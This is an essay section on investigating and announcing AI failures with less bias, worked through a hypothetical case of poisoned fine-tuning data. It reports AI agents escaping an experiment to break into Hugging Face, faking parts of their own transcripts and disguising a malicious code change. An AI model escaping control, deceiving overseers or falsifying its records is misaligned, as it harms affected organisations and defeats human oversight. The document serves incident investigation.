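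Everyone in the experiment received the training, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have improved simply by answering similar questions a second time. They also took the second questionnaire in the same session, when they had just heard what it was about. Half the participants took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so the improvement can't be explained by the second set being easier. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits of training carried over to real decisions, but their own experiment did not test this.

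The results conflict with Dror's view less than they seem to. The participants learned a skill, how to test a theory, and then answered questions that called for it. None of them had to judge ambiguous evidence after hearing about a confession. The researchers also measured whether people thought they were less biased than average. Most still did after the training, and those who became more modest were no more likely than the others to improve at testing theories. Greater awareness of their own bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

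Training may help investigators choose better tests, but it would be unwise to rely on it to protect someone who has already heard the official explanation. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, likewise argue that self-awareness is not enough and recommend procedures such as LSU-E. Their point about self-awareness is reasonable, but LSU-E has less experimental support than training does.

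### Cost, delay and missing information

Laboratories often cite cost as a reason not to use blind testing. Houston's programme, which slips mock cases into examiners' normal work, needed expensive supplies at the start. After that, preparing the samples cost little compared with ordinary proficiency tests, except in toxicology. Blind verification should cost less for a laboratory that already pays for a second examiner, since the main change is hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second. The extra expense comes from resolving the disagreements this reveals.

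The other methods are not especially slow. Participants in the Iowa experiment finished in two hours or less, including the ACH tutorial for those who received it. But none of these experiments measured how long a safeguard would delay an urgent investigation, and real cases can involve thousands of items of evidence instead of sixty. It would make sense to save the slower methods for evidence that is ambiguous and likely to affect the conclusion.

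The most serious objection to LSU-E is that examiners may miss something because nobody told them to look for it, as happened in the murder case where a laboratory tested only for semen and overlooked the blood. LSU-E is meant only to delay relevant information, and a case manager who knew the circumstances could have asked for a blood test without naming a suspect. Examiners could still miss something if the manager misjudges what is relevant, so they should be able to ask for more information, and the file should record what they requested and when it arrived.

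Withholding information is hardest at the scene, where an investigator may need to know immediately what happened to work safely or to save evidence that will soon disappear. The review *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how anyone could apply LSU-E there. Dutch forensic team leaders told researchers that it is hard to stay open-minded once someone has labelled an incident a particular type of crime, yet they still rely on investigators to be objective. The review recommends briefing investigators in neutral terms and having them record what they hear before and during the examination. This record would not undo the influence of a police chief's theory, but a later reviewer could see which decisions the investigators made after hearing it.

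## How could an AI failure be investigated and announced with less contamination?

A company could combine several of these safeguards with the methods for preserving and replaying AI failures. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, so the plan below is a proposal supported by partial evidence. The example is again Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical financial firm, whose AI assistant uses another company's model. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The dates, figures and test results are invented unless attributed to a source.

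Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". It covers evidence and testing but not blind reading or the order in which analysts receive information, so those steps are adapted from forensic practice.

| Step | Origin | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze logs and versions | Proposal by Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Untested as a procedure |
| List rival causes | The same proposal, plus methods from intelligence analysis | Mixed results among analysts |
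| Have one analyst read the traces without the company's theory | Forensic practice | Less bias in experiments on other kinds of work |
| Record confidence, then reveal context in order | Forensic practice | Better records, but no proven benefit from the order alone |
| Replay the case | Proposal by Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Small experiments on AI systems |
| Get an outside review | Blind verification, adapted | Second examiners disagree more often when blind |

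### The first morning

On Monday 2 March a client complains about a purchase she never approved. A compliance officer finds that the assistant has recommended the same product to many other clients. The firm should first stop the harm by cutting off the assistant's access to transactions and suspending its advice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, also puts containment before diagnosis. Its lead author works for an AI underwriting company.

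Switching a system off or rolling it back can destroy evidence, so engineers should make copies first if that takes only minutes. They should copy the text assembled as the model's input, the records of tool use and transaction checks, the document store, the assistant's instructions and settings, and the reported model version. Each copy should have a timestamp and a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

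The firm can't copy the model, so it should ask the provider that day, before any update, to keep the deployed version and its fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt the model to this job).

The copies will have gaps, which the file should list. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on AI agents that investigate computer failures, warns that a timed-out query or a search of the wrong period is not evidence that a symptom was absent. If the firm keeps records of its transaction checks for only two weeks and the file doesn't say so, a later reader could assume that the checks found nothing before that period.

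### Listing the explanations

By noon an engineer has found that the store contains a suspicious document praising the product. The chief executive concludes that hackers planted it. That hypothesis is sensible, but before testing it the investigators should write down the alternatives and what would count against each.

| Possible cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The suspicious document | The assistant still steers clients after engineers remove it |
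| Hidden instructions in clients' messages | It steers clients whose messages contain none |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A model tuned without the suspect examples still steers clients |
| A model update | The steering began before the update |
| The firm's own instructions, such as a sales target | The steering continues without them |
| Weak transaction checks | The same purchase fails when engineers retry it with the same settings |

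Weak checks could explain the unauthorised purchase but not the weeks of bad advice. The firm therefore has two failures to explain, and they may have different causes. An announcement that names only one cause would obscure this.

Five of the six causes come from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, whose list also includes harm without any attack. The sixth, the firm's own instructions, is an addition prompted by Trout and colleagues' advice to check whether an assistant's instructions put inappropriate pressure on the model.

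Investigators can easily overlook the possibility that an AI failure involved no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and found 92 safety failures with no adversary. An attacker triggered all 1,054 cases in a security test that the paper compared with the registry. An engineer trained on such tests might look for a hacker first. But the registry includes only events that became public, so a firm can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

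A list of possible causes should always include "something else", because even a careful list can omit the right answer. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, it said it did not know which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents were running an unreleased OpenAI research model. The rest used a public OpenAI model with its hacking filters deliberately turned off for a test. Both of Hugging Face's guesses assumed that someone had chosen a model for an attack, but the agents had escaped from a company's own experiment.

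### Reading the traces without the theory

The firm now has one engineer follow up the chief executive's theory, while an analyst who has not heard it reads the traces. A case manager tells the analyst what the assistant was supposed to do and asks her where it first went wrong. The firm pursues the theory because it may be right. In the trials on Volvo's mining trucks, the only analyst to explain one fault fully was the one who had seen the reporter's theory.

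The manager also has to choose which traces she sees. If they all come from conversations in which the assistant retrieved the suspicious document, she will suspect the document. A better choice would be a random sample of conversations about investments, including some from before the trouble began and some in which the advice was sound.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI supplied came from a search for signs of the intrusion and contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, selected by whether an agent had used the message board where the attack was organised. METR learned only then that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts.

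The analyst records her first judgement and her confidence in it. The case manager then reveals further information in a planned order, and she records any change. The table shows her percentage estimates for the cause of the steering. "Model" covers both poisoned fine-tuning and an update.

| What she has just learned | Document | Model | Hidden instructions | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
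| The traces alone | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| The steering began on the day of a model update | 40 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| It continues in a replay without the document | 7 | 54 | 16 | 23 |
| It continues when engineers test the model by itself | 1 | 84 | 2 | 13 |
| The chief executive blames hackers and the document | 1 | 84 | 2 | 13 |

The third row follows from Bayes' theorem. She thinks that if the document caused the steering, there is a 10% chance the steering would continue without it, since a second cause might produce the same behaviour. If something else caused the steering, she puts the chance at 90%. Multiplying the four earlier estimates by these chances gives 4, 31.5, 9 and 13.5, which add up to 58. The document's share is 4 out of 58, or about 7%.

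For the fourth row, engineers run the prompts on the model without the firm's documents, instructions or tools. Trout and colleagues suggest this test to separate the model's faults from those of the software around it.

The investigator hears the chief executive's theory last and would have to justify any change she made afterward. The record is also fair to the chief executive, because it shows that the investigator herself first considered the document the most likely cause.

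In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version of the case, the provider links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm's report then grades its confidence in each claim by how much access the investigators had. Confidence is high for the poisoning, medium for the account of how the failure unfolded, and low for the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed.

Access is a useful starting point for such grades, but the quality of the evidence matters more. Saved transcripts can show what the assistant told clients even if nobody can explain why it said it. A grade of "high" is generous for the poisoning claim because the tracing methods are so approximate. The provider could test it by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect examples and replaying the same conversations.

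### What an outside review can add

The firm and the provider each have a reason to blame the other, so both need an independent reviewer to check their conclusions. The reviewer should read a sample of the evidence before seeing either company's account.

METR's review shows the benefits and possible limits of such an arrangement. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed OpenAI's researchers and requested more data, which led to the broader set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

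OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover and could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

A review can be accurate within its scope and still leave out the decisions that made the failure possible. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" and point out that OpenAI had missed chances to notice the agents' activity since late May, about a month before the period METR was asked to examine.

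The financial firm should therefore let its reviewer choose the period and the sample. If the firm needs to redact something, the reviewer should be free to say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR had a similar right, and stated at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### The first statement

The firm can't wait for any of this before telling its clients. If the chief executive wrote the announcement at noon on Monday, it might read:

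> Criminals planted a false document in our AI assistant's files, which caused it to recommend a fraudulent product. We have removed the document, and the assistant is safe to use again.

The firm has found a suspicious document, but it doesn't know who put it there or whether it had any effect. The assurance of safety is more dangerous than the accusation, because clients may start following the assistant's advice again while the real cause remains. AECL made the same mistake when it told hospitals how much safer the Therac-25 had become.

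A better statement would give verified facts, immediate precautions, the explanations still open and the time of the next update:

> Since at least 9 February, our AI assistant has recommended a fraudulent investment product to 212 clients. On 27 February it bought the product for one client without her permission. We have switched the assistant off. If it has recommended an investment to you since 9 February, please call us before sending any money. We do not yet know the cause. We are examining the model, the documents and messages it read, recent updates, and our own instructions and transaction checks. We have not ruled out an attack or a mistake by our staff. We will post an update here by noon on Wednesday, even if we still do not know the cause.

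The firm could also mention the document if it added that nobody yet knew whether the document had influenced the assistant. But it has little reason to do so on the first day, because clients can't act on the information and many would assume the document caused the failure.

Hugging Face included most of these elements in its July statement. The company described how the intruders got in, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. But it did not say when it would post the next update, and one reader asked below the statement whether there was a way to receive future notices.

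### Correcting a premature statement

Suppose the firm published the chief executive's version, and the provider later ran the fine-tuning test. The correction should name the new cause, since the warehouse fire experiments suggest that a bare denial may leave people relying on the old one. It should also explain what changed the firm's mind:

> Correction, 11 March: On 2 March we said that a false document had caused our AI assistant to recommend a fraudulent product. That was wrong. In tests, the assistant kept recommending the product after we removed the document. The cause was a set of false examples in the data used to train the assistant. When our supplier trained a version without them, that version did not recommend the product. We do not know who added the examples. Our transaction checks also contributed because they did not require a client's approval for purchases under $5,000,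 and we have changed this. We were also wrong to say on 2 March that the assistant was safe. If you have followed its advice since then, please call us. Our original statement remains below.

This separates the cause from the contributing factor and doesn't assign blame. If the tests had ruled out the document without identifying another cause, the firm should say so and list the explanations it was still testing.

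If a firm keeps its original statement available when it updates its account, readers can see what it used to believe. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI updated its account of the July intrusion, for example to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. It argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting unless they are made silently.

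### Two proposals from 2026

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons discuss cases that went badly in order to learn from them without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for clinical AI. The process has five steps: detecting the event, filling in a standard form, preserving evidence, reviewing the case with people from several disciplines, and tracking the repairs. At the start, staff try to save enough information to reconstruct the event, not to decide who was at fault.

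Clinicians use the form to record what the AI system was given, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what harm resulted. Unlike the European Commission's draft form, it has no question about the likely cause. If the logs or the model version are missing, reviewers record this as a limitation and continue. They also avoid blaming only the AI system or only the clinician.

In one of the five example cases, a doctor asks an AI model about a refill of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can be fatal if someone takes a weekly dose every day. The patient's bottle says "daily", and her old records don't specify how often she should take it. The model recommends a daily refill. Mui and colleagues classify the mechanism partly as deference to an erroneous external source, the bottle. That is plausible, but they don't report testing whether the model would make the same mistake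 without the bottle's instruction. Investigators using a standard form can therefore avoid a premature attribution at the start and still make one at the review.

Two clinicians classified all five cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. Their initials match those of two of the framework's authors, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would agree. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively, and that staff are more likely to report a problem when they already suspect AI.

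Another proposal, posted online in 2026, covers the first 72 hours after an incident at a company developing the most advanced models. The company first preserves evidence and separates its observations from its interpretations. It then writes a preliminary report that ranks the competing explanations, states its confidence in each conclusion and records disagreements among investigators. An independent evaluator checks this work, and public officials decide what risks to accept. By the third day, the public should know whether access to the model is paused, who is investigating and when to expect more news.

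Its author describes it as an early-stage idea meant to attract criticism, and asks whether this division of responsibility is workable. One weakness is that it already lists the likeliest explanations for a hypothetical incident, beginning with the model having reproduced its training data. Investigators who start with a ranked list may give the first item too much attention, as fingerprint examiners did when given shuffled search results. The third day would also be too late for the financial firm, whose clients could lose money on the first day.

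### When danger requires a guess

Both proposals allow urgent action, as any plan for investigating a failure must. A firm can act on a hypothesis that it should not announce as a finding.

Suppose that on Monday morning the firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the document store is corrupted. If it is, leaving it connected for another day will cost clients $500,000. Disconnecting it will cost the firm $30,000. The expected loss from waiting is $100,000, so the firm should disconnect it, as it should at any probability above 6%. But if the firm announced that the document store caused the failure, it would have an 80% chance of being wrong by its own estimate.

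People can still mistake a precaution for a finding about the cause. If the firm disconnects the store and switches off the assistant's advice at the same time, the bad recommendations will stop regardless of what caused them. An engineer who looks only at the result may think it confirms the theory about the document, and journalists may assume that whatever the firm disconnected was to blame. The firm should therefore record why it took each precaution and tell the public that it was a precaution.

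A provider that suspects its fine-tuning data is poisoned should warn its other customers at once, because they may be at risk too. A message such as "We are checking the training data, so please suspend automatic transactions" gives them enough information to act. The provider may have to mention a possible cause so that customers know what to inspect, but it can also state how confident it is and what evidence would change its assessment.

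### Rumours and lawyers

When a firm says nothing, other people tend to supply an explanation, as reporters did in early news stories about the Cruise crash. The model statement gives reporters something to publish on the first day, which reduces this risk but can't remove it. Some clients will see "we do not yet know" as evasive, particularly if the firm has misled them before.

The firm can deny a rumour when it has evidence against it. If people claim that the assistant emptied clients' accounts, and the transaction records show a single unauthorised purchase, the firm should say that the records show only that purchase. It can't use those records to promise that none of its staff was involved, because they don't establish that.

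Lawyers may accept the model statement more readily than the chief executive's, because it accuses nobody and makes no promise of safety. They are more likely to object to the analyst's table, which a client could later use in court. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of liability leads companies to hide forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence, and they see signs of this in cyber insurance. They want governments to change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies have less reason to hide what they learn.

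Hospitals may have a partial solution. Mui and colleagues note that reviews conducted within a qualifying patient safety system can receive legal protection, which helps staff speak candidly. A similar rule could protect the financial firm's preliminary judgements, but it should not cover the underlying logs, or the firm could use it to withhold the facts from the people it harmed. Without such a rule, the firm's lawyers may well advise against recording confidence levels at all, and the plan offers no good way to prevent this.

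### Engineers and small teams

Engineers repairing the assistant need to know about the update, the document and any earlier faults. The plan allows this, since only the second analyst reads without being told the theory. She can join the repair once she has recorded her first judgement, which may take only a few hours.

The repair team would still benefit from seeing the whole list of possible causes. *Diviner* points out that when an automated investigator gives no answer, the person responding to the failure keeps looking, but plausible, unsupported advice can divert them and delay the repair. Such advice from a chief executive can presumably have the same effect.

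A company with three engineers can't appoint a case manager, a blind analyst and a separate repair team, but it can ask whoever reads the traces to write down what they see before reading their colleagues' theories. Someone from another department could choose the sample of traces. These measures are untested, and they won't help if everyone involved has already heard the theory.

An AI model could act as the second reader, as long as its prompt leaves out the company's explanation. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

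The AI reader does not need to be the most expensive model. In one set of tests by Raj and colleagues, Sonnet 5 did about as well as Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5 when both were told to keep searching for evidence. But METR found that its AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it wrote an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. An AI reader might likewise accept the financial assistant's claim that the fraudulent product suited its clients, so a person should check the conversations behind the AI reader's main conclusions.
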